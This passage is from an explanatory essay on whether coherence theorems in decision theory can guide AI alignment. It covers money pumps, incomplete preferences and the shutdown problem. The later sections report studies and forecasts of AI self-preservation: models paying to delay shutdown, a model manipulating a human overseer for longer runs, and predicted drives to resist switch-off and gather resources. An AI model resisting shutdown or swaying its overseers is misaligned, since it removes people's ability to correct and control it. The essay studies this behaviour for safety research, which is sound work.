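# Are Coherence Theorems That Engineers Could Use a Tractable and Worthwhile Goal for AI Alignment Research?

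## What coherence theorems say and what engineering use would require

Coherence theorems are results in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. They link whether an agent avoids some kind of self-defeating choice to whether its choices are consistent in some exact sense. An agent here is anything that picks among options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. According to *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, the general form is that an agent incurs a given penalty if its beliefs or behaviour cannot be viewed as consistent in a given way. The consistency is usually that of an expected utility maximizer, an agent whose choices can all be described as taking the option with the highest probability-weighted value.

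Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people intend, have discussed coherence theorems since about 2007 because the theorems appear to provide knowledge about machines that nobody has built yet. Researchers disagree about whether they really do, and about whether it is worth trying to find a more precise version that an engineer could apply to a working system.

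### Utility and the money pump

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains expected utility with the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with the umbrella is worth 5 to the walker, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry without the umbrella is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 in any weather, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. Utilities therefore carry more information than a ranking, because they also determine which risks the agent will accept.

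Some preferences fit no set of utilities. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The first two preferences require Memphis to have a higher utility than Chicago, and the third requires it to have a lower one, which is impossible. Suppose this agent lives in Memphis and will pay a ten-dollar fare to move to any city it prefers. It pays to go to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, and so spends thirty dollars to end up where it started.

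Decision theorists call such a sequence of trades a money pump. The agent finds each trade acceptable, but together they leave it worse off by its own standards. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that an available alternative (here, staying at home) was better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

An agent that knows all three offers in advance can avoid the simple pump by reasoning backwards. It would pay to go from New York to Memphis, so leaving Chicago would mean ending up in Memphis, and it prefers Chicago. It therefore stops in Chicago after one fare. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson finds the simple version unconvincing for this reason, and *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a trap that works even on an agent with foresight. The agent is first offered the chance to stay in Memphis for a small fee. If it refuses, it is offered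 New York. If it refuses that too, it can choose between Chicago and staying in Memphis for free. At the last step it would choose Chicago over Memphis, so at the middle step it would choose New York over Chicago. Its first choice is therefore between New York and Memphis with a fee. It prefers Memphis even with the fee, so it pays to stay in a city it could have kept for free. Any money-pump argument thus depends on assumptions about what the agent knows of coming offers, and anyone who tests a real system this way has to control that knowledge.

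### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known result in the area is the one that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Its objects are lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each of a finite set of outcomes, for instance Memphis with probability 0.7 and Chicago with probability 0.3. Write $L \succeq M$ when the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M, and $L \succ M$ when it strictly prefers L. The theorem has four axioms:

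- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $L \succeq M$ or $M \succeq L$, or both. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if $L \succeq M$ and $M \succeq N$, then $L \succeq N$. This axiom excludes the three-city cycle.
- Continuity: if $L \succ M \succ N$, there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that $pL + (1-p)N \succ M \succ qL + (1-q)N$. No outcome is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it overrides everything else.
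- Independence: $L \succeq M$ exactly when $pL + (1-p)N \succeq pM + (1-p)N$, for every lottery N and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, changes nothing.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome ω such that, for all lotteries,

$$L \succeq M \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega).$$

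Conversely, an agent with such a function satisfies the axioms. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, as with temperature scales.

One can construct u from an agent's choices between gambles. Suppose a traveller ranks Memphis first, New York second and Chicago last. We assign Memphis the value 1 and Chicago the value 0. We then offer the traveller a choice between New York for certain and a gamble that gives Memphis with probability p and Chicago otherwise, and raise p until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.7, New York has utility 0.7. Completeness and transitivity provide the ranking, and continuity guarantees that such a p exists. Independence lets the traveller replace New York in any larger lottery with the equally valued gamble. Every lottery over the three cities therefore reduces to a gamble between Memphis and Chicago, and the traveller prefers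 whichever lottery gives the higher probability of Memphis.

Results of this type are called representation theorems. They show that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, a utility function can represent those preferences. An agent that violates an axiom has no utility function of the required kind, but showing that it loses anything as a result takes a separate argument, such as a money pump, with its own assumptions. Even when the axioms hold, the function need not exist anywhere inside the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that fitting a description in terms of probabilities and utilities is different from having them, since the same agent also fits rival descriptions on which it does not maximize expected utility.

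A trained AI system has a policy, which is a rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action from what it has observed so far. It has no preference relation that anyone can inspect. Engineers judge a policy by its results, and one measure is regret, the shortfall from the best possible performance on the same task. A delivery robot that completes 92 drops on a route where a perfect policy would complete 100 has a regret of 8 drops. Unlike the axioms, which either hold or fail, regret comes in degrees, and engineers can estimate it by running the system if they know what the best performance would be.

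### From theorems to a forecast about AI

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist then working on self-improving software, used this theory to predict how such software would develop. A machine with a complicated history has no particular reason to obey anyone's axioms, so Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, recast the axioms as protection against "vulnerabilities", which are ways of using up resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. Evolution removes only the vulnerabilities that animals actually encounter. Omohundro recalls a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper every day for a month, because its ancestors had never faced bumpers. A system that can examine and rewrite itself would anticipate vulnerabilities it has not yet encountered and remove those it could fix without using too many resources. The limit of that process is an expected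 utility maximizer.

A chess machine whose utility is the number of games it wins will resist being turned off, because it can't win games while it is off. It will do this even though no programmer gave it a survival instinct. It will also try to acquire more hardware and energy, because these would let it win more games. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will appear unless something explicitly counteracts them, a condition that later retellings sometimes drop.

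Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, wrote the most widely read version of the first half of the argument. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he works through cycles, inconsistent trades and bad bets, and concludes that a sufficiently advanced AI would by default look to humans at least approximately like an expected utility maximizer. He acknowledges that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that humans could not spot the remaining mistakes of a much more capable machine, so it would still look coherent to them. This claim about how the machine would look is weaker than Omohundro's. Yudkowsky also says in a footnote that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not proofs that a mathematician would accept.

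The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out the argument in steps. The first premise, which he rejects in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), is that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as an expected utility maximizer. The second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies. The conclusion is that these agents will be representable as expected utility maximizers, and that such agents are likely to seek power and to fight attempts to shut them down.

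The first step needs a proof, while the second is a forecast about what training and competition produce. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) gives a cautious version of this forecast, suggesting that competition may over time select for agents that are well modeled as maximizing an objective, since an agent with cyclic preferences ends up poorer. Levine also notes that reinforcement learning, the dominant method of training AI agents, scores actions with a numerical reward, but that a trained agent often does not adopt that reward as its goal.

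The last step depends on the content of the utility function, which the axioms do not restrict. If the chess machine's utility function ranks defying its off switch below losing every game, its preferences still satisfy all four axioms, but it does not defy the switch. To conclude that a coherent AI would resist being switched off, one must also assume that most goals an AI might plausibly acquire include no such penalty. That may well be true, but no representation theorem establishes it.

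### What an engineer would ask for

A load limit for a beam makes a useful comparison. Take a steel beam that rests on a support at each end, with a hoist hanging from its middle. Ignoring the beam's own weight, the largest safe load is

$$P_{\max} = \frac{4\sigma S}{L},$$

where L is the span, S is a number that depends only on the shape of the cross-section, and σ is the stress the designer is willing to allow. With a span of 4 metres, an S of 200 cubic centimetres and an allowed stress of 150 megapascals, the limit is 30 kilonewtons, the weight of about three tonnes.

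The designer can measure the span with a tape and find the steel's strength by pulling samples apart. Lowering the allowed stress by 5 per cent lowers the load limit by 5 per cent. Before anyone hung a load, the designer defined failure as permanent bending of the steel. The formula also covers untested loads, and the limit determines whether the workshop may lift a two-tonne engine.

A coherence theorem fit for comparable use would have to meet five requirements. They are stipulations, stricter than any standard decision theorists apply to their own work. A theorem can meet none of them and still be true and illuminating.

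1. Its premises are measurable on a trained system. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms range over every lottery, and even three outcomes generate infinitely many. Sure outcomes are easier: a set of 100 has 4,950 pairs to put to the system and 161,700 triples in which a cycle could hide, which is within reach for a language model. Measurement alone is not enough, however. Levine describes the "time horizon" of an AI system, the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which it succeeds about half the time. That figure had reached about sixteen hours for software tasks by May 2026. It is a real measurement of agency that needs no definition of a goal, and for the same reason it gives no information about what the goals are.

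2. It tolerates approximate satisfaction, with a stated error. A single cycle among a thousand outcomes breaks transitivity, and with it the guarantee of a utility function. Every real system will have such flaws, because exact updating of beliefs and exact maximization over all possible futures are far too expensive to compute. A usable theorem would have a form such as "if at most 1 per cent of triples are cyclic, then some utility function predicts all but so many per cent of the choices", with the second number worked out.

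3. Its utility function is over something specified in advance. Otherwise every behaviour qualifies. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a passenger who paid to fly to Paris and back. The passenger, who wanted the trip, is unmoved. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the point general: any history of behaviour is consistent with a utility function that ranks that very history highest. The agent circling between three cities may simply like driving. Gustafsson blocks this escape by treating two outcomes as the same when rationality requires indifference between them, which is a reasonable rule for a philosopher and an unhelpful one for a test engineer, who has no instrument for what rationality requires. The engineer has to write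 down beforehand what counts, say the city and the bank balance at the end of the day.

4. It yields a conclusion about untested situations. In a limited sense the classical theorem does this already. Once the reformed traveller's utility for New York is known to be 0.7, the theorem predicts the choice between any two gambles on the three cities. But the prediction rests on the assumption that the axioms hold for those untested gambles too, and it does not extend to an outcome that was never on the list. Safety questions are mostly about such outcomes, for instance what an agent does when it first finds that it can disable its own monitoring.

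5. It produces a number on which a decision can turn. "Representable as an expected utility maximizer" describes a harmless system and a dangerous one equally well. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs something to set against a threshold, such as an upper bound on the probability that an agent will give up part of its assigned task to avoid shutdown.

Researchers have responded to this gap in three ways, and much of the debate took place in forum posts collected in LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments*. Some try to formalize the arguments, as John Wentworth and David Lorell did when they proved a small coherence theorem. Thornley denies that theorems of the advertised kind exist. Others prefer to study trained agents directly because they expect to learn more from what those systems do than from axioms about what an ideal agent would do.

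## The dispute over whether coherence theorems exist

In the 2023 post, Thornley rejects the first step of the argument about AI, the claim that theorems link avoiding dominated strategies to maximizing expected utility. Writers on AI risk had relied on this claim for about fifteen years, often without naming a theorem. Thornley collected the results they did name and checked what each one proves.

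### What the cited theorems prove

Three of the results are representation theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes probabilities as given. Leonard Savage's starts from preferences among acts whose outcomes depend on the unknown state of the world, and derives both the agent's probabilities and its utilities. The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem also derives both, but in a framework where the agent has beliefs about its own acts. None of the three theorems involves losses, trades or dominated strategies.

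Cox's theorem and the Dutch book arguments concern beliefs. Cox showed that degrees of belief that obey certain rules are probabilities on some scale. Dutch book arguments do involve a sure loss. An agent that is 60 per cent confident of rain and 60 per cent confident of no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 on tickets that together pay exactly $1. A companion argument shows that agents that revise their beliefs by any rule other than the standard one are also open to a sure loss. But an agent can meet all these conditions on belief and still have preferences that fit no utility function.

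The complete class theorem comes closest to being a coherence theorem. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes. Route A delivers 8 parcels on a dry day and 2 on a flooded one, route B delivers 5 on either, and route C delivers 4 on either. Route B dominates route C because it delivers more in both conditions, so no probability of flooding makes C the best choice. Routes A and B are undominated. A is the best choice when the probability of flooding is below one half, and B is the best choice when it is above. More generally, in the finite form of the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes the expected score for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances.

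That is a real link between dominated strategies and expected utility, but the theorem presupposes a score for every outcome, which means it assumes Completeness and Transitivity. If the robot cared about both parcels and wear on its motor, with no fixed rate of exchange between them, it would have no such score and the theorem would not apply. Omohundro's derivation, which seems to be where the claim originated, omits Completeness, and Thornley argues that this leads Omohundro to mistake the absence of cycles for a full ranking.

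Critics replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Yudkowsky's wording was as loose as Arbital's and allowed any penalty and any kind of consistency. One critic gave a small theorem of this kind. Suppose that for any two situations, an agent has a price it would pay to move from the first to the second, which is negative if it would need compensation. Suppose also that no round trip costs it a positive total. Then if it would pay to go from situation 1 to situation 2 and from 2 to 3, it must demand payment to go from 3 back to 1, because otherwise the round trip would cost it something.

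Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it shows little. It rules out cyclic preferences, which is far short of establishing expected utility maximization, and it assumes a price for every pair of options, which amounts to assuming Completeness. By the end of the exchange, both sides agreed that an agent with complete and transitive preferences that avoids dominated strategies can be represented as an expected utility maximizer. They still disagreed about whether leaving out "complete" is an error or ordinary abbreviation, and about whether earlier critics had already made the point in other words.

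Thornley has the stronger argument about the missing word, and the whole dispute depends on that word. But the post's title overstates the result. Some theorems do connect self-defeating choices to a form of consistency, and Wentworth and Lorell later proved another, about choices made for a distant outcome.

### Preferential gaps

Completeness requires an agent to either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference without being indifferent, and his test is to improve one option slightly. An indifferent agent would then prefer the improved option, so an agent that still has no preference violates completeness.

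An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer one of them once it gains an eleventh bill. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither, and might still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. This person has a preferential gap, even though they would rather have the egg and a dollar than the egg alone. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the egg with a dollar must have a higher utility than the egg alone, and the album would need the same utility as both.

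In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) call such preferences ubiquitous in ordinary life and argue for revising decision theory to accommodate them.

An agent's repeated choices can reveal a gap in its ranking, even though it has to choose something each time. Suppose an agent takes the egg with a dollar over the plain egg 99 times in 100, and splits evenly between the plain egg and the album. On the usual model of noisy choice, in which the odds depend only on the difference in utility, it should take the egg with a dollar over the album 99 times in 100. If it splits evenly between those two as well, no utility function with that kind of noise explains its behaviour.

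The objection is stronger when an observer sees only one run. One participant in the debate correctly noted that any single sequence of actions by a careful agent with gaps in its preferences could also have come from a utility maximizer. An observer may get only one run from a person, but engineers can restart a trained model from the same state thousands of times.

### The money pump for Completeness

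The standard argument against gaps is a money pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997 and Gustafsson discusses in *Money-Pump Arguments*. In the egg and album example, the agent starts with the egg and a dollar and knows both offers in advance.

- Node 1: the agent can keep the egg and the dollar, which ends the game, or swap them for the album.
- Node 2: if it swapped, it can keep the album or swap it for the egg without the dollar.

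The agent has a preferential gap between the album and either version of the egg, so its preferences permit a swap at node 1 and another at node 2. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with the egg but without the dollar, when it could have kept both.

However, the agent doesn't have to swap twice. In Gustafsson's trap for cyclic preferences, the agent acts on a strict preference at every step. Here it could equally well stop at either node. Thornley therefore proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. At node 2 the agent has already turned down the egg with a dollar, so the policy rules out taking the egg alone, and the agent keeps the album. It doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so the policy doesn't require it to act against its preferences.

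Thornley proves that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. An agent without that knowledge or foresight might lose the dollar, but because of its ignorance rather than its preferences. Thornley gives the proof for three outcomes and notes that it generalizes. The proof for any finite number of outcomes can go as follows. Let T be the options the agent has turned down and S the outcomes still open to it. Call an outcome in S allowed if the agent does not strictly prefer anything in T to it.

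1. At least one outcome in S is allowed. The agent foresaw where moving on would lead, and it would have stopped if everything ahead were worse than something it was giving up.
2. Pick an allowed outcome y. If the agent prefers nothing else in S to y, it can choose y and violate neither the policy nor any preference.
3. Otherwise there is some x in S with $x \succ y$. This x is also allowed. If there were a t in T with $t \succ x$, transitivity would give $t \succ y$, and y would not have been allowed.
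4. Put x in the place of y and repeat. Transitive strict preferences cannot run in a circle and S is finite, so the process ends at an allowed outcome to which the agent prefers nothing available.

The policy makes the agent's choices depend on its past. An agent that first encounters the album and the plain egg may take either, but one that has given up the egg with a dollar must take the album. Theorists who hold that only future consequences should matter will object. Also, an AI agent that starts each session with no record of its earlier trades cannot follow the policy.

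Gustafsson's book contains money pumps for the other axioms too, but they do not solve the problem. Gustafsson himself says that the arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity assume Completeness. They are also about what rationality requires of an agent, whereas the argument about AI depends on a prediction of what advanced agents will be like. A machine can work very well without meeting a philosopher's standard of rationality. The case against cycles of strict preference survives these objections.

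### Petersen's formal version

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns the informal argument into a set of theorems. It defines a choice rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which an agent compares whole plans. The agent discards any plan if it strictly prefers another, along with any plan it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. It may then pick any remaining plan that no other remaining plan beat at an earlier stage. This last condition serves the same purpose as Thornley's policy.

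Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. The proofs don't require full transitivity, only that no cycle of "at least as good" judgements contains a strict preference. They also allow for chance events. For an agent that plans afresh at every step, the result holds if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. For an agent that reasons backwards, the result holds without that condition, but it does require the clause about earlier stages. Without that clause, the agent can miss a sure gain.

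A further worry is that, after enough choices under this rule, past refusals could restrict the agent so much that it behaves as if it had complete preferences, which Petersen calls trammelling. Petersen argues that trammelling does not occur if the agent knows which choices lie ahead, and gives the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule has set off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this does not show that it preferred hay.

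Petersen proves a bound for the harder case, in which an agent meets options it had never conceived of. If outcomes are sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two outcomes within a class but none across classes, the choice stays arbitrary between at least as many outcomes as there are classes. Eggs and albums bundled with varying amounts of cash form two classes. New offers may push the agent towards the best egg bundle and the best album bundle, but they never make it rank one above the other. The bound doesn't cover chance events, and the argument about known choices is conceptual, not formally proved.

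In the comments, Wentworth objected that this moves the problem to the agent's initial choice of plan. Suppose an agent picks at random between a plan in which someone presses its shutdown button and one in which nobody does, then carries out that plan against all interference. Its operators will not care that both plans were permissible. Petersen answered that permissibility matters because an agent with no preference between two plans has no reason to spend resources shifting the odds between them, and that other parts of Thornley's proposal have to prevent actual interference with the button. Petersen had not yet formalized an agent with all those parts. The theorems therefore show that gaps need not make an agent exploitable, but they do not settle whether its operators could switch it off.

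### Would an agent close its own gaps?

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, give a different reason to doubt that gaps will last. Even if an agent with gaps can avoid exploitation, it might do better without them. Wentworth had defended gaps four years earlier, before changing position.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the two of them form a committee that shares a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping. Wentworth's utilities are 3 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 1 for anchovy, while Lorell's are 2, 1 and 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the committee does too. The committee has a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings, because one member would veto a swap in either direction.

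Suppose the committee is equally likely to start with mushroom and get one offer of anchovy, or to start with anchovy and get one offer of pepperoni. With the vetoes in place, it refuses either offer, so it ends with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. Wentworth's expected utility is 1.5 and Lorell's is 2. If they agree beforehand to drop both vetoes, the committee ends with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises their expected utilities to 2 and 2.5. The committee also now has a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. If one offer is likelier than the other, they can drop the veto on the likelier offer only some of the time, so that the chance of ending with anchovy stays the same and probability moves only from mushroom to pepperoni.

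Thornley replies that the veto rule causes the loss. An agent can keep its gaps and follow Thornley's Caprice Rule instead. Under this rule, the agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on all of its utility functions and better on one, then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. An agent that holds mushroom and knows it can trade through anchovy to pepperoni will not finish with mushroom. An agent that does not look ahead may finish with mushroom, but it won't notice that it missed anything, so it has no motive to change its preferences.

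Wentworth objected that an agent that thinks ahead may still not know which offers it will get. Thornley answered by treating the uncertain future as a gamble. If trading mushroom for anchovy gives the agent an even chance of later getting pepperoni, the trade amounts to an even gamble between anchovy and pepperoni. The agent makes the trade if it prefers that gamble to mushroom. If it also has a preferential gap between the gamble and mushroom, keeping the mushroom is no mistake by its own standards.

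A stricter rule would favour the gamble, since it sometimes turns out better than mushroom and never worse. But when preferences have gaps, always favouring such options leads in a circle. The rule puts the album above a coin flip between the album minus a dollar and the egg plus a dollar, and that coin flip above the egg. It also puts the egg above a coin flip between the egg minus a dollar and the album plus a dollar, and that coin flip above the album.

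Gaps do cause trouble under uncertainty in another kind of case, known as opaque sweetening. A coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, then someone adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin landed, the agent doesn't consider the contents of the right box worse than those of the left. Yet the left box offers the same chances of the egg and the album, plus a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent is required to prefer the left box. If they are right, an agent with gaps must have more preferences among gambles than a permissive theory would require, but it can still have a gap between the egg and the album.

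Wentworth and Lorell's strongest argument is that a designer, or the algorithm that adjusts a model during training, can compare results over many runs and complete the agent's preferences even though the agent itself sees no reason to. Thornley conceded that training might do this, and that an agent with gaps in its preferences may not mind losing them. An agent that prefers x to y has a reason to resist any change that would make it choose y, but an agent with a gap between x and y does not, because neither choice looks bad to it. Thornley called this a serious limitation and did not have a solution.

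Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch, and it depends on assumptions such as shared beliefs about future offers. It does not show that agents with gaps in their preferences must pursue dominated strategies, but it makes it uncertain whether those gaps would survive in a trained system, and only training one can settle that.

### Training agents not to care when they shut down

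Thornley's interest in gaps comes from the shutdown problem, which is how to build an agent that works competently, shuts down when someone presses a button, and tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press. Thorstad (2026) sets out one of Thornley's theorems in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably act to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause it. An agent with complete preferences can avoid both only by being exactly indifferent, and any small improvement to either outcome would end that indifference, whereas a gap would remain.

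Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events with the same time until shutdown. Such an agent prefers a good hour's work to a bad hour's work but has no preference between one hour of work and two. Thornley proved that this property, together with some further conditions, implies Neutrality, which means that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between different shutdown times.

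To train for this, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, devised a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length. They tested it on simple agents in gridworlds, which are small boards of squares where an agent moves about to collect coins. The agent plays the same board many times. On run number i, a coin of value c earns

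$$\lambda^{\,n-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m},$$

where n is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Take λ = 0.9 and two lengths. After two short runs, a third short run multiplies the coin's reward by 0.9, while a long run multiplies it by about 1.11. Over many runs the agent does best by mixing the lengths evenly and collecting all it can within each. The simple agents learned to do roughly this.

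Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the work to neural networks and language models. In one of their gridworlds, the game ends after two steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds a third, which brings a more valuable coin within reach. They measured how randomly the agent chose between game lengths by entropy, which is 0 if it always picks the same length and 1 if it splits evenly between two. They measured usefulness as the fraction of the available coins that the agent collected, given the length it chose. On boards they had not trained on, agents with an ordinary reward scored 0 for randomness and 0.64 to 0.67 for usefulness, depending on the training algorithm. Agents with the new reward scored 0.75 to 0.77 for randomness and 0.74 for usefulness. The gain in usefulness surprised the researchers, who suspect that random choice reduced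 overfitting.

Cullen and colleagues fine-tuned two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Each prompt offered a better and a worse result at the default shutdown time, and another such pair with extra time. On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, both trained models avoided the worse results and split almost evenly between the two better ones.

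A second set of 500 prompts tested Neutrality, which the training did not directly target. In one prompt, a model drafting a speech has a 60 per cent chance of early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40 per cent chance of late shutdown, with a score of 9. It can interfere to change the chances to 30 and 70 per cent, but its scores then fall to 3 and 8. Interfering raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that maximized the expected score would interfere. A neutral model would not, because interfering lowers its score by one point whether shutdown comes early or late.

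| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing extra time (first set) | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Mean probability of paying to delay shutdown (second set) | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts on which paying was the likeliest answer (second set) | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

How good this result is depends on how the model picks its answers. If the model always gives its most likely answer, the model almost never pays to delay shutdown. If it samples from its probabilities, as deployed language models commonly do, Qwen still pays about three times in ten. At that rate, a model with ten separate opportunities would have about a 97 per cent chance of paying at least once.

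Thornley's theorem derives exact Neutrality from exact premises, but it has no error term to bound the departure from Neutrality when the premises hold only approximately. Qwen came very close to the premise that the researchers measured, with a randomness score of 0.998 out of 1, but still missed Neutrality by 0.297. One of the other conditions may have failed, or small departures from the premises may have large effects. An engineer would need to know which explanation is correct, but could not tell from the theorem.

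On control prompts where delaying shutdown improved the score at every shutdown time, Qwen favoured delay, as a neutral agent should. Llama remained reluctant to delay, which suggests that it had partly learned a simpler rule of leaving shutdown alone. That might be useful for safety, but it is not the property in Thornley's theorem. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model was told explicitly in its prompts that it could get a longer run by influencing a human overseer. Training reduced the rate at which it did so from 91 to 47 per cent.

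Thorstad objects that the method makes agents less capable and that the usefulness score doesn't reflect the loss. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long game offers 100. An agent that chooses each game half the time and collects every coin available gets a perfect usefulness score, but it averages 50.5 coins when it could have had 100. The loss has no upper limit, since the long game could offer any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure departs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. Thornley has argued that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, and the team plans to test this. Until they do, we won't know how much less capable the method makes agents at jobs where they should ask for more time.

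Thorstad also questions whether the remedy is needed. Thornley's theorem assumes that an agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the shutdown button, only about what follows. But a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and an agent that gives weight to human wishes may comply for that reason. This objection fairly limits what the theorem proves, but it is less reassuring about an agent whose goals have gone wrong, which is the case Thornley's proposal is meant to cover.

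An agent can escape the theorem by giving up Continuity instead of Completeness. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) solve their version of the shutdown problem this way in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Their agent ranks options first by whether they respect the shutdown instruction and only then by how well they serve the task, so no amount of task value can outweigh the instruction. They use incomplete preferences for a different purpose, to model people who cannot compare two options and whose forced choices would otherwise look irrational to the machine. Their solution is theoretical, and they warn that an agent would have difficulty learning from preference data that a person's preferences depend on the instruction the person has just given.

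## Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about choices made for a distant outcome

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so learning that an agent is an expected utility maximizer gives no information about what it will do. This objection applies even to agents with complete preferences. John Wentworth and David Lorell replied to it in 2024 with a theorem about agents that care only about the final outcome.

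Shah's construction is short. Take any policy, and award 1 point at each step where the agent does what that policy prescribes after that exact history, and 0 otherwise. The policy earns the maximum score. A robot that twitches in some arbitrary pattern is then a perfect utility maximizer. (If the run can end early, the function must also award nothing after the first deviation. Otherwise the agent could gain by breaking the pattern once to stay in operation longer.)

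A robot that only twitches is not expected to seize power. Shah concluded that the argument for dangerous AI must also assume that the system cares about outcomes, which no coherence theorem establishes. Shah thought people probably would build systems that pursue goals, but for reasons that don't depend on these theorems.

Yudkowsky has since replied that training supplies the premise. If training grades later outcomes, strategies that run in circles score badly, so training removes both those strategies and any preference for running in circles. Shah's defenders accept this as a reason but point out that it isn't a theorem. One of them imagined a class of teenagers with a pretend stock market who don't care how much play money they end up with. They only want the share prices to show funny numbers, so their market would be full of easy profits that nobody takes. Another participant answered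 that these pupils would soon run out of money, and that anyone who did care about it would then dominate the trading.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, made the more basic complaint that nobody had explained what it means for a real agent to be coherent. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to preferences at a single moment, between lotteries with known probabilities, but claims about AI concern what a machine does over time with imperfect information. Ngo considered two ways to extend the idea. If preferences are over states of the world, they can't express some sensible goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read a certain book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world in any one year may not show whether the author has succeeded. If preferences are over whole histories, any behavior counts as coherent, for the reason Shah gave. A real agent also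 never faces exactly the same choice twice, since by the second time it is at least older and has new memories.

Ngo compared utility to the health points of a character in a video game. One can prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they take too much damage, but nobody could design an artificial liver by trying to maximize its health points. A critic replied that theorems that gave doctors such a number for triage would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help with triage, but not with understanding how a liver works.

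### Working backwards from the end

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell consider an agent that acts in steps up to a final time T. At each step the agent sees the state of the world and acts, and the state and the action together determine the next state. Each final state has a value, and nothing earlier has any value in itself.

The final values determine the value of every earlier state. Write V(S, t) for the best final value that the agent can still reach from state S at time t. Then

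$$V(S,t) = \max_{S' \text{ reachable from } S} V(S',t+1).$$

Suppose the traveller from the earlier examples gets 1 for ending the trip in Memphis, 0.7 for New York and 0 for Chicago. The only roads run from Chicago to New York and from New York to Memphis, and each takes a day. With one day left, being in Chicago is worth 0.7, because the traveller can still reach New York. With two days left it is worth 1, because the traveller can reach Memphis. A policy is optimal exactly when every step leads to a next state with the highest value available.

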